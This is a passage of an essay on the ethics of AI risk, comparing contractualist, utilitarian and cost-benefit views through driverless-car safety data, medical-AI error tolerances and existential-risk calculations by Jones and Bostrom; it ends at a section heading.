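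One way out is to consider each person's prospects beforehand instead of what happens to the eventual victim. Johann Frick argued for this approach, called ex ante, in 2015. Scanlon originally focused on the eventual victim, an approach Suikkanen calls ex post in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*. Rüger describes Frick's example of a virus that will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine saves them all but paralyses one of each child's legs. The other gives each child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of no protection.

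The second vaccine will kill about a thousand children. Each of them loses more than any child does with the first vaccine, so the ex post view favours the first, even though it paralyses a leg in each of a million children. If full health is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0, the second vaccine gives every child an expected value of 9.99, compared with 8 for the first. Every parent would therefore choose the second for their own child's sake.

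This is a persuasive argument for the second vaccine, and a utilitarian would agree with the result. Frick's view runs into difficulty when it is already settled who the victims will be but nobody knows their identities. *Intertwined Fates and Why Ex-Ante Contractualism Cannot Handle Them* (2026) describes an infection that will cause everyone to lose a finger. A vaccine prevents this but kills the exactly ten people who have a certain gene. If nobody knows who they are and the population is large enough, the vaccine improves everyone's prospects, so the ex ante view supports it. If somebody found a list of the ten names, the same view would forbid it.

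In a similar example from Rüger, a villain holds 26 hostages in boxes. He can fire at the weakest box and kill the person inside, or fire at the others and leave those 25 people slightly disfigured. When the boxes are transparent, contractualists spare the person in the weak box. When they are opaque, each hostage's expected well-being is 9.62 if the villain fires at the weak box and 9.52 if he fires at the others, so Frick's view permits the killing. Rüger finds it hard to see why opaque boxes should matter.

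Part of the disagreement is about what a risk is. *Risk and Rights* (Steigleder, 2012) reports Stephen Perry's argument that risk is not itself a harm. If a toxin makes a quarter of workers ill because of something in their bodies, each worker either will or won't fall ill, and the 25% reflects only what observers don't know. AI systems often work in the same way. If a detector always gives the same answer for the same X-ray, the X-ray determines whether it will miss that patient's fracture.

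Frick has a partial answer. The ex ante justification is that a policy offered each person the best prospects, given the information that could reasonably be obtained. If a cheap test would identify the ten people with the gene, nobody could honestly offer them that justification without running the test.

Frick also concedes that individuals' prospects don't always determine the right choice. Suppose that rescuing a trapped miner would use up money that could cut the risk of death for 100 other miners from 3% to 1%. Frick would rescue the trapped miner, whose claim is far stronger than anyone else's, although the safety work would save two lives on average. With 1,000 other miners, the safety work would save twenty lives on average, and Frick accepts that if enough miners would benefit, it should take priority because of its effect on total well-being. Rüger calls this ad hoc, since defenders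 of the ex post view could also appeal to total well-being whenever their theory had an unwelcome implication.

*Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012) describes a dilemma for contractualists. If they consider actual outcomes, they find it hard to justify the risks that most public policy creates, and if they consider only expected outcomes, it is unclear how their view differs from cost-benefit analysis. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* adds that considering only expected outcomes can't explain why victims of a risky but useful practice deserve compensation. It may be best to choose policies by people's prospects and decide compensation by what actually happens to them. This requires two principles instead of one, but societies already treat road accidents roughly this way.

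### Lives, money and a single scale

Another objection is that some losses can't be measured on the same scale. Frank Ackerman, an economist, and Lisa Heinzerling, a lawyer, argued in *Priceless* (2004) that lives, health and nature have no meaningful price. If they are right, we can't determine which filter is better by dividing the cost of wrongful refusals by the value of a statistical life.

Defenders of cost-benefit analysis reply that money is limited, so we have to choose between safeguards. If we refuse to compare them because we consider life priceless, many people may die whom the same money could have saved, as Tengs and colleagues' figures for toxin control and medicine suggest.

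The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, the best-known defender of cost-benefit analysis, also argues that it corrects mistakes in how people think about risk. Erman and Möller (2018), in *The Interdependence of Risk and Moral Theory*, describe a critique by Andreas Christiansen, who splits this claim into two arguments. Christiansen accepts that the analysis corrects false beliefs about how severe a harm is and draws attention to neglected costs, but thinks this supports only part of the method. He denies that people make an error when they value statistical lives differently in different settings, and thinks there can be good reasons for doing so.

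Spending more to prevent some deaths than others seems right where the risks differ in kind. A city might reasonably spend more to protect pedestrians from driverless cars than to protect mountaineers from avalanches, since the mountaineers chose the danger. But that reason doesn't justify spending very different amounts to protect similar people from similar harms. It shows that a single price for saving a life may be too crude, but not that lives and money can't be compared at all.

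Peter Eckersley made a more mathematical objection in 2019, aimed at machines. Eckersley, in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues that AI systems making high-stakes decisions about people's lives should not have an objective function, meaning a rule that ranks every possible outcome from worse to better. The argument uses theorems by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, one of which goes roughly as follows:

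1. Start with a population of very happy people. Make each of them slightly happier and add a great many people whose lives are barely worth living. Nobody has lost anything, so the result seems no worse.
2. Now give everyone the same low well-being, a little above that of the added people. If there are enough of them, the gain in equality makes this at least as good.
3. Make everyone slightly better off, but still barely happy. This is clearly an improvement.
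4. By these steps, a huge population of barely happy people is better than the original one. But most people think that some very happy population is at least as good as any population like that.

These judgements form a cycle, so no ranking can be consistent with all of them. Eckersley says impossibility theorems of this kind apply to the value of a statistical life and to the quality-adjusted life years that Britain's National Health Service uses to compare treatments.

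The theorem applies less to error rates than this suggests, because it concerns choices that affect how many people exist, and moving a filter's threshold rarely does. For a fixed group of people, total well-being ranks the options without cycles, although critics may dislike the ranking. Eckersley expects similar contradictions between other goals, such as freedom and knowledge, and cites some early results about fairness, but the population theorem doesn't establish those contradictions.

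Eckersley's remedy is to let the machine treat some pairs of outcomes as incomparable. At least two comparisons in the circle have to stay open, because if only one does, the others together imply an answer to it. With incomparable options, the machine could ask a person, look for a better option, choose at random or do nothing. A utilitarian would reply that each of these is also a choice with consequences, and that the person asked still has to compare the options. Asking is still sensible when the designers themselves disagree about the answer.

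### An emergency line that mishears some callers

Suppose that a city of a million people uses an AI system to answer emergency calls and send ambulances. It is much faster than the human operators it replaced, but it often misunderstands callers with a particular accent, who make up a tenth of the population. The deaths from slow responses each year, all invented, are as follows:

| | Human operators | AI system | AI system, with operators for the minority |
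|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths in the majority (900,000 people) | 90 | 15 | 15 |
| Deaths in the minority (100,000 people) | 10 | 25 | 10 |
| Total | 100 | 40 | 25 |

If the first two columns were the only options, a utilitarian would keep the AI system because it prevents 60 deaths a year. Harsanyi's chooser would agree, since the average risk falls from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 25,000. But keeping operators for the minority, as in the third column, would prevent another 15 deaths a year, worth $213 million at $14.2 million each. Operators for a tenth of a city's calls would surely cost far less, so a utilitarian would hire them, which would also satisfy the critics.

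The theories disagree if the third option isn't available, perhaps because nobody can tell in time which callers need an operator. Rawls's rule would favour the human operators, because the AI system raises the worst-placed group's risk from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 4,000. Hansson would also object, unless the minority got a fair benefit in return, such as more ambulances in their districts, paid for with the city's savings. A right with a cut-off of 1 in 1,000 would not rule out the AI system. On Thomson's view, the city might be allowed to use the system if the benefit was large enough, but it would owe the minority compensation.

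Scanlon's followers would disagree about whether to judge the arrangements by outcomes or by prospects. Those who look at outcomes would say that somebody dies under either arrangement, so the strongest complaints are equal and the AI system is better because fewer people die. Those who look at prospects would say that the AI system raises each minority member's risk of death by 1.5 in 10,000 and lowers each majority member's by only about 0.8 in 10,000. On that view, the minority has the strongest individual claim, and the city should go back to human operators.

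That last conclusion depends on the city knowing whose speech the system gets wrong. If nobody had compared its errors by accent, every resident's risk would appear to have fallen to 1 in 25,000, and the system would be justified on the ex ante view. A developer could then make its product easier to justify by not testing it on different groups. Frick's condition about the cost of finding out mostly prevents this, because comparing error rates by accent costs far less than building the system.

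## Is it enough for an AI system to make fewer errors than people?

The imaginary emergency line would pass one common safety test, because it causes fewer deaths in total than the human operators did. Engineers call this test positive risk balance, and it requires a machine to cause no more harm overall than the people it replaces. Most of the argument about it concerns driverless cars.

Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) gave the test an early official form. It concluded that the state should license automated driving only if it promises less harm than human driving, "a positive balance of risks". If it does, the risk that engineers can't remove is no reason to keep it off the roads. But the commission's rules also put the protection of individuals ahead of utilitarian considerations and forbid sacrificing people who had no part in creating the risk.

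The test also needs a measure of harm. According to *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020), people usually compare death rates, but a better comparison would also include injuries and check whether the cars put pedestrians and cyclists at greater risk. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) quotes an industry white paper that promises fewer crashes than an average human driver. The choice of measure can change the result, because a self-driving car could have more minor crashes than a human driver but kill fewer people.

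### The argument for early deployment

The best-known argument for letting driverless cars onto the roads early comes from a model of American road deaths. In RAND's *The Enemy of Good*, Kalra and Groves (2017) compared a policy of allowing the cars once they are 10% safer than the average driver with policies of waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. They ran the model on 500 scenarios, which varied how fast people buy the cars, how fast the cars improve, whether people drive more, and whether ordinary cars become safer too. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of them:

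| | Early introduction | Late introduction |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at the start | 10% better than the average driver | Nearly perfect |
| Time until the cars drive 80% of all miles | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

The first cars contribute little to this difference. Cars that were 10% safer and drove a tenth of all miles would prevent about 400 of 40,000 deaths a year (40,000 × 0.1 × 0.1), while cars that were 90% safer and drove 80% of all miles would prevent 28,800. An early start makes the larger reduction come sooner, because buyers take decades to switch and the cars improve by being driven.

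Kalra and Groves found no combination of assumptions under which waiting saved lives over the long term. In the worst case, it led to more than half a million additional deaths. The policies led to about the same number of deaths only if the cars improved quickly without widespread use, which the researchers thought implausible.

That now looks more plausible. Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs driverless taxis that have reached an injury-crash rate about 80% below that of local drivers, after covering less than 0.01% of the distance Americans drive in a year. This doesn't refute the model, because city streets in good weather are easier to drive on than the country's roads as a whole. But it weakens the case for selling cars that are barely safer than human drivers, though it gives no reason to hold back much safer ones.

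A regulator also can't use the model to determine whether a particular car is 10% safer. Kalra told Transport Topics that nobody yet knew how to demonstrate this. Kalra warned that a backlash after one bad crash could stop the industry. Kalra thought the right standard was probably between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. RAND disclosed that Kalra's spouse was president of a self-driving start-up and said this had not influenced the report.

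In a 2016 commentary, RAND even considered allowing self-driving cars that were not yet as safe as human drivers, since early use might improve them fast enough to save lives overall. A utilitarian could accept that, but critics of utilitarianism would point out that the people killed in the early years are not the people saved later.

### What people accept

Many people want machines to do better than humans, but the evidence about how much better is weak. One widely quoted figure comes from a hospital in Copenhagen that had begun using AI to grade knee X-rays for osteoarthritis. The system got its first patient wrong, and the team was surprised by its own scepticism afterwards. In *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?*, Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues (2023) report asking colleagues at a morning conference what error rate they would accept on such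 X-rays from staff, and then from AI. The 44 people in the analysis, who included secretaries as well as radiologists, accepted an average of 11.3% for humans and 6.8% for AI.

In an earlier validation study, the system made errors in 13% of cases. At that rate, it would get the first patient wrong about one time in eight, so the team's experience was not unusual. Human readers had error rates of 10–14% on a similar task. The staff's limit for AI would therefore have excluded both the system and all of those human readers.

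The gap between 6.8% and 11.3% is less reliable than it looks. Everyone answered the question about humans first, which may have influenced their second answer. The averages also exclude one person who would have accepted errors in 30% of cases from humans and 80% from AI. Including that person would change the averages to about 8.4% for AI and 11.7% for humans, and the reported figures imply that the difference would no longer be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

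A larger survey found similarly high expectations among specialists in Australia and New Zealand. Scheetz, Rothschild and colleagues (2021), in *A survey of clinicians on the use of artificial intelligence*, analysed 632 responses from eye doctors, skin doctors, and radiologists and radiation oncologists. For disease screening, 64% wanted AI to be better than the average specialist. For supporting a specialist's diagnosis, 80% did, and between 19% and 31% of each group wanted it to be better than the best specialist. Specialists have little use for advice less reliable than their own judgment, which may explain why they demanded more of AI when a doctor would check its answers. Only 5% to 20% of each professional college's members responded, and four in five respondents had never used AI in their clinical work.

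Patients may be even stricter. For *Women's perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography* (2024), Viberg Johansson, Dembrower and colleagues interviewed 16 women at a Stockholm hospital where a trial was using AI to help read breast scans. The women forgave radiologists' mistakes much more readily than the AI's, and most expected the AI to make none. Yet many would accept AI if it found more cancers than radiologists did, and they preferred extra false alarms to missed cancers. The hospital had invited 63 women, and those who took part had unusually high trust in healthcare, so the interviews are better evidence of people's reasons than of how common those reasons are.

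In experiments by Liu and colleagues, people wanted driverless cars to be substantially safer than human drivers before accepting them (summarised in Rafe and Das, 2026, *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement*). Shariff and colleagues (2021) trace such demands partly to distrust of algorithms and to greater outrage when a machine causes the harm. Rafe and Das used a nationally representative American survey to test whether worry about dangerous local drivers makes people rate AI drivers more highly. Worry raised their ratings slightly, but worried people were also less enthusiastic about AI in general, and the two effects nearly cancelled out.

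### Waymo's record

Opinions matter less if the machines are already much safer than people, and driverless taxis now have a long enough record to check. Waymo compares its crashes with those that average local drivers would have had over the same distance, regardless of who was at fault. Its analysis covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver, in five metropolitan areas, through June 2026. The published rates and reductions imply roughly these numbers:

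| Type of crash | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 182 | 1,023 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% |
| Injury, involving a pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% |
| Injury, involving a cyclist | 9 | 65 | 86% |

The human figures come from police reports. Waymo adjusts them for the parts of each city where its cars drive. It also adjusts them for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports, except in the row for serious injury or death. Without the adjustment for unreported crashes, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%.

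The percentages depend on the human drivers as well as the cars. Waymo's injury-crash rate was similar in Phoenix and San Francisco, but the reduction was 71% in Phoenix and 90% in San Francisco, where people crash more than three times as often per mile. In September 2026 Waymo announced that "at least 841 people" had avoided injury. This figure is the estimated number of injury crashes prevented. It assumes that average local drivers would otherwise have driven all the miles Waymo's cars drove, though some passengers might have taken a bus or stayed at home.

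Quartz (2026) reported that critics want more independent evaluation because much of the data comes from Waymo. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, published an independent evaluation in July. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) draws on federal crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and counts only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer of these crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes.

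The institute's results varied widely between cities. Waymo's cars had 76% fewer police-reportable crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. The study also depends on mileage that Waymo provides voluntarily. Other companies don't publish theirs, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates. Waymo's own researchers, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, also complain that the federal reports lack mileage.

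Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways, where its cars have driven relatively little. In November 2026, according to Fortune, California barred the company's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said no collisions or injuries resulted, and paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. Its good record on city streets did not show how its cars would perform on freeways, just as the Taipei detector's results on old X-rays were a poor guide to its performance in the emergency department.

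Waymo's cars have still driven too few miles to show with statistical significance whether they kill fewer people than human drivers do, so the company doesn't yet report deaths separately. Their mileage is just short of the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated would be needed even with no deaths. The national average used in that calculation is also a poor benchmark for city streets.

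The fall in serious injuries makes a fall in deaths likely, because the two often result from similar crashes. But with only three serious-injury crashes, the true reduction in such crashes could plausibly be from about 85% to 99%. The figures also combine many versions of the software, and a bad update could make the next version more dangerous than these figures indicate.

### Which human drivers?

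The average human driver is a strange benchmark because the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. If, to use invented numbers, a tenth of all driving accounted for half of all crashes, the other nine-tenths would have a crash rate of 56% of the average (0.5 ÷ 0.9). A car that was 10% safer than average would crash about 60% more often than those careful drivers, so replacing them with such cars would lead to more deaths. A car that was 82% safer than average would still crash about two-thirds less often than they do. The choice of benchmark therefore matters much more for the cars RAND proposed to admit than for Waymo's.

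The claim that an AI system is "safer than the average driver" fails to persuade many people, partly because most people rate their own driving as above average (Nees 2019, cited by Rafe and Das). Many of them must be wrong about their skill, but a sober and attentive driver does have a lower risk than average.

Stricter benchmarks already exist. UN and EU rules for approving automated vehicles compare them with "a competently and carefully driven manual vehicle" (Nolte, Brettin and colleagues, 2025, *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving*). In some of its research, Waymo uses a model of an unimpaired driver who is watching the hazard, but it can't calculate a crash rate for such drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. Another benchmark is people driving newer cars, which have better safety features. In a study of insurance claims over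 25 million miles, Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than people driving recent models, so the age of the cars explains little of the difference.

A crash in Santa Monica shows that the verdict on a self-driving car can depend on which human driver it is compared with. On 23 January 2026, during the morning drop-off at an elementary school, a child ran out from behind a parked SUV and a Waymo car hit them. The car had braked, and the child had minor injuries. Waymo argued that the incident showed the safety benefit of its cars, and its defenders said that a human driver would have hit the child at a higher speed. Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* (2026), a newsletter article, contrasts this with the view of Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years. Koopman compares the car with a careful and competent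 driver, who would have noticed the crossing guard and the double-parked cars and slowed down before any child appeared. A model of how fast people react once they see a child can't show whether the car was already going too fast.

*Better Than Whom?* is somewhat sympathetic to this standard but raises two serious problems with it. If regulators decide only after a crash what a careful driver would have done, they can find fault with the car every time. A higher standard can also delay cars that would have replaced drunk and distracted drivers. The article proposes fixed rules, written in advance, for places where the danger is obvious, such as school zones during drop-off. This seems right and needn't cause much delay, because a company can make its cars slow down near schools without taking them off other roads.

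### Bias or reason?

Some of the extra strictness towards machines is hard to defend. A patient whose knee X-ray is misread is no better off because a person made the mistake. If the Copenhagen hospital rejected a system that was about as accurate as its staff, its patients would suffer about as many errors and its radiologists would have less time for difficult scans. But there are good reasons to treat the same error rate differently in machines and in people.

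Two of the women in Stockholm gave one reason for holding AI to a stricter standard. They said that a radiologist who misses a few cancers affects a few patients, while a software fault could affect everyone. Suppose that each of 1,000 clinics has a 1% chance of a serious fault this year. If the faults are independent, about ten clinics will have one. If the fault is in software that all the clinics share, there is a 99% chance that none will have it and a 1% chance that all 1,000 will. The expected number is ten either way, but 1,000 simultaneous faults are usually more than 100 times as bad as ten, because no clinic is left to take over the others' patients. However, one update can repair every copy once somebody finds the fault, so how much stricter the standard should be depends largely on how quickly somebody would find it.

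Machines also make mistakes that no person would. Koopman imagines a robotaxi hitting a child on a sled because its training never covered that situation. People protect themselves partly by predicting what drivers will do, and they can't predict errors like this. Such an error also suggests that the tests missed something, so the true error rate may be higher than the measured one. But people make mistakes that machines don't, such as driving drunk, and the injuries are just as bad.

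Pedestrians' lack of consent to sharing the road with driverless cars is a weaker reason, because they never agreed to share it with drunk drivers either. They have a stronger complaint if the cars move risk onto them. Koopman imagines robotaxis that eliminate the risk of death for their wealthy passengers but triple it for pedestrians. About 7,500 pedestrians died on American roads in 2022, so tripling that number would bring total road deaths to about 22,600, well below the present total of around 40,000. Pedestrians would still have a reason to object under Hansson's rule about fair exchange. So far they have little reason to object to Waymo on these grounds, because it has reduced pedestrian injury crashes by a larger percentage than injury crashes overall.

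People also want someone to blame. Some of the Swedish women held the radiologist responsible even for the software's mistakes, and the German commission expected responsibility for crashes to shift from drivers to manufacturers, operators and public bodies. Blame affects who pays and who has a reason to fix the fault, but it is a poor measure of safety. In one of Koopman's examples, another driver runs a red light and the driverless car has time to stop but doesn't. The driverless car might not be blamed for the crash, although a better one would have avoided it.

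Perhaps the best reason to expect more of machines is that they are cheaper to improve. Retraining one radiologist improves one person's readings, while a software fix can improve readings in every hospital that uses the software. A utilitarian who adds safeguards as long as their benefits justify the expense should therefore aim for a lower error rate in widely used software than in a person. This justifies continuing to improve a system that already matches people, but not keeping it out of use in the meantime.

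### Koopman's schoolchildren

The strongest challenge to positive risk balance is a thought experiment in Koopman's *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?* In it, every car in America becomes driverless overnight, and road deaths fall from about 40,000 a year to 10,000. But all 10,000 victims are children on marked crossings in school zones, hit by speeding cars that ran red lights. Koopman doesn't expect this to happen, but doubts that anyone would celebrate the 30,000 lives saved.

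Koopman concludes that a car should have to meet several minimum conditions, including at least these:

- It causes no more harm overall than comparable human-driven vehicles.
- It avoids crashes as well as a competent professional driver.
- It doesn't substantially raise the risk to any identifiable group of road users.
- It has no unresolved defect of the kind that leads to a safety recall.
- It obeys the rules of the road, except where a reasonable driver would break them.
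- It does nothing that could cost a human driver their licence.
- It conforms to the industry's safety and security standards.
- It doesn't increase the harm from transport as a whole, for example by drawing passengers away from safer trains and buses.

A good result on one condition can't make up for failing another. Each condition covers problems that others don't. For example, if every car in a city drove like an average 18-year-old, there might be no specific defect to recall, but the roads could be more dangerous than they are now. Once a car meets all the conditions, Koopman sees no reason to hold it back until it is perfect.

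On the last condition, Waymo says its service would cause a net rise in crashes only if it increased total driving by more than 80%. If its figures are right, the margin is even larger, because cars with 18% of the human crash rate would have to drive more than five miles for every human-driven mile they replaced before crashes rose. That calculation doesn't cover passengers who would otherwise have taken a train.

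A utilitarian would reply to the thought experiment that the 30,000 people who survive matter as much as the children. Bringing back human drivers would save at most 10,000 children and lead to 40,000 other deaths. Even if a child's death counted as twice as bad as an adult's, as it did for a time in American product-safety guidance, human drivers would still do more harm. A child's death would have to count as at least four times as bad to change the result.

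The utilitarian would also look for a third option, as with the emergency line. Deaths that all happen in the same way should be unusually easy to prevent, and the company could keep its cars away from schools until it had fixed the problem. Koopman would presumably demand the same, so the two views disagree only when no such fix exists.

In that case, Koopman's argument is more convincing as a prediction about the public than as a moral rule. Outrage over the children could well end driverless cars, and a utilitarian would have to count the lives lost as a result. But a strict ban on raising any group's risk would forbid almost every change, because there is nearly always some group that does worse if road users are divided finely enough. Koopman would ban only substantial increases. Somebody then has to decide which increases are substantial, and it is hard to see how they could do so without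 weighing the added risk against the benefits.

The conditions are still useful to a utilitarian because they can reveal a danger long before it shows up in death statistics. Nobody was hurt when Waymo's cars entered the closed part of the freeway, so the incidents added nothing to its injury figures, but they revealed a fault that could have killed a construction worker. That was a good reason to pause freeway trips before anyone died. The pause also has a risk, since some passengers will now travel on freeways with human drivers, and Waymo has driven too few freeway miles for anyone to say which is safer.

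## Do the same trade-offs hold when the harm could be catastrophic?

When Waymo's cars entered a closed section of freeway, the company could stop the trips, look for the fault and try again later. Many AI researchers worry about a harm that nobody would survive to correct. Somebody might use an AI system to design a virus far deadlier than smallpox, or developers might lose control of a superintelligence, a system much more capable than people at almost everything. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers. Their median estimate of the risk that AI wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its future, called existential risk, was 5% or 10%, depending on the question.

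### The arithmetic of extinction

A 1% chance of killing 8 billion people is 80 million expected deaths. At the $14.2 million that the US Department of Transportation assigns to a statistical life, preventing them would be worth about $1.1 quadrillion, roughly ten times what the world produces in a year. Many countries use lower values, but even at a tenth of the US figure, the total would still be about a year of world output.

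So far this is the same calculation as for a chatbot filter, with a much stricter result. But the calculation is less reliable for extinction than for a car crash. Extinction can happen only once, so good and bad luck can't average out over many decisions. Developers also couldn't learn from the accident or compensate the victims.

Extinction would also kill everyone at once. If nobody knows who the victims will be, each person faces the same risk of dying whether there is a 10% chance that everyone dies or a certainty that a tenth of humanity does. A method that counts only individual risks treats the two cases as equal. Jones (2023) uses such a method in *The A.I. Dilemma* and acknowledges that many people would disagree. If a tenth of humanity died, the 7.2 billion survivors could rebuild and have children.

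Nobody has a past frequency of AI catastrophes to start from, either. Nuclear engineers had a milder version of this problem. For the American Reactor Safety Study of 1975, they estimated the probabilities of the smaller failures that make up a reactor accident, then combined those probabilities. Jackson, Raman and colleagues explain in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) that this works when engineers can list in advance how a system might fail, which they can't do for general-purpose AI. Estimates of extinction risk therefore rest mostly on judgement. With a world population of 8 billion, revising a guess from 1% to 0.1% lowers the expected deaths by 72 million.

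### Ten million years for one percentage point

Utilitarians can use the size of the future to argue for speed or for safety. *Astronomical Waste*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003), begins with the argument for speed. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10¹³ stars. If ten billion people could live around each star, the supercluster could hold 10²³ people at a time, and every second of delay in settling it would lose more than ten trillion possible lives.

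But delay loses only the beginning of that future, while extinction loses all of it. If people could use those stars for a billion years, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save an average of 10 million years, or 1% of that time. Bostrom concludes that a standard utilitarian should accept a delay of over 10 million years for that reduction in risk.

This argument gives great weight to tiny probabilities. A one-in-a-trillion cut in extinction risk, multiplied by 10²³ people, is worth 100 billion lives, more than the number of people alive today. Nobody can tell whether a safety measure lowers the risk by a trillionth or raises it by that much. The argument is more useful for measures with effects large enough to estimate.

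It also treats the absence of future people as a loss. On a person-affecting view, only people who are alive now or will exist anyway matter. The loss from extinction would then be about 40 years of life for the average living person, which Bostrom compares in scale with world poverty and disease. Someone with this view has to balance safety against speed, because new technology might arrive in time to save living people from dying of old age.

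### How much risk is wealth worth?

Jones considers how long a society should run an AI that makes it richer but might destroy it. Each year of use raises consumption by a fraction g and carries a probability δ of extinction. Let v be the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. For an average American these are about $250,000 and $40,000, so v is about 6. Another year of AI has an expected cost of δ × v and a benefit of g, both as shares of a year's consumption, so it is worthwhile as long as

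v < g/δ

Jones assumes very fast growth of 10% a year and, for illustration, a 1% yearly risk. The society should then keep going until v reaches 10. The value of v rises as people get richer, because they have better lives to lose and gain less from each extra dollar.

How fast v rises depends on γ, which measures how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as consumption grows. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, and v rises with the logarithm of consumption. Raising v from 6 to 10 then requires a 55-fold increase in consumption (e⁴), or 40 years of growth at 10%. The chance of extinction over those years is 1 − e^(−0.4), about one in three. If γ is 2 and today's consumption counts as 1, well-being is 7 − 1/c and v is 7c − 1. v then reaches 10 when consumption is 57% higher, which takes four and a half years and carries a 4% risk of extinction.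 If γ is 3, the acceptable risk is 2%.

When γ is 2, well-being is 6 today and can never exceed 7, however rich people become. A society that expected to stay at 6 would therefore accept at most a 1 in 7 chance of extinction in return for infinite wealth. If it expected ordinary growth instead, the limit would fall to 1 in 14.

Jones calculates such limits for a risk that people take once, when they adopt the AI:

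| γ | 10% growth | Infinite wealth | 10% growth and lives twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Longer life raises the limits so much because its value isn't capped the way the value of wealth is, so a second century of life is worth far more to most people than a second fortune.

The first row is the least believable. If γ is 1 or below, people should accept any risk short of certain extinction in exchange for infinite wealth. Jones finds this unappealing, and economists usually assume a higher γ. A limit of a few per cent is therefore more credible than one in three if wealth is the only benefit. But the yearly risk matters as much as γ. If it is 2% instead of 1%, g/δ falls to 5, and a society where v is already 6 should never switch the AI on.

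People with different incomes would also disagree. If γ is 2, someone who consumes half as much as the average American has a v of only 2.5 and would gain from running the AI even at a 2% yearly risk, while the average American would want to switch it off. Unlike a worker who chooses a dangerous job for higher pay, neither can take the risk without imposing it on the other.

Jones leaves out the possibility that waiting could make the AI safer. Houlden (2024) added it in an extension of *The AI Dilemma* and, after correcting an error in the code, found that some pause was best in certain cases.

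### Paying to lower the risk

Society can also spend money to lower the risk. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year of American output per person. In his 2025 paper, Jones assumes that spending can remove at most half of a 1% risk, and that spending a whole year's output would remove a quarter of the risk. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of output every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. For comparison, the United States gave up about 4% of its output to limit Covid-19, which had a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

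A 0.67% risk of killing everyone in the world still means about 54 million expected deaths. Under this calculation, those deaths are acceptable for the same reason that the Taipei hospital would eventually stop rereading X-rays.

Jones also ran ten million simulations with different assumptions. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of output, but in a third of the runs it was zero, because the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it. The case for funding safety research therefore depends as much on evidence that it works as on evidence of danger. These results ignore future generations. Including one future generation the same size as today's population raises the first estimate, 15.8%, to 29.5%.

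### Surgery or roulette?

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, takes up the person-affecting view again and compares building superintelligence to risky heart surgery. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence might cure the diseases and ageing that kill most of them. Bostrom assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and would have about 1,400 if everyone's risk of death stayed at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If launching the system kills everyone with probability x, it raises life expectancy when

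(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any risk below about 97%. If success added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

The 97% figure shows how much risk an enormous assumed benefit can justify, but it is a bad guide to acceptable risk. By the same calculation, it would be justified to kill 96% of people for certain so that the other 4% could live for 1,400 years. Bostrom's later models give less weight to each extra year as lives get longer, and they justify less risk. As Bostrom notes, few people would toss a coin between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately.

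The more practical question is how long to wait for a safer system. Suppose launching today has a 20% chance of killing everyone. In Bostrom's simple models, each person has a constant 1 in 40 chance of dying each year, so 97.5% of people would still be alive after a one-year wait. Waiting that year would save more lives than it loses only if it cut the risk by more than about two percentage points.

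That makes short delays look more harmful than they are. At 170,000 deaths a day, only about 0.8% of the world's population dies in a year, so cutting the risk by 0.6 percentage points would be enough to justify a one-year delay. On these figures, lowering the risk by one point is worth a wait of six to 18 months. In *Astronomical Waste* it was worth 10 million years, and the difference comes almost entirely from counting possible future people.

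For many of the assumptions Bostrom tried, the best delay is between a few months and a few years. Safety work is likely to progress fastest once developers have the finished system to study, so Bostrom recommends reaching that point quickly and pausing there. The length of the pause should depend on what developers find in testing.

In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom reads *Optimal timing for superintelligence* as a case for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom replied, in the online discussion of the paper, that the person-affecting view was not one to endorse on its own but might be part of a better one. That is a reasonable defence of the exercise, but it also means that nobody should quote the results as a recommendation.

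### Rules that don't need a probability

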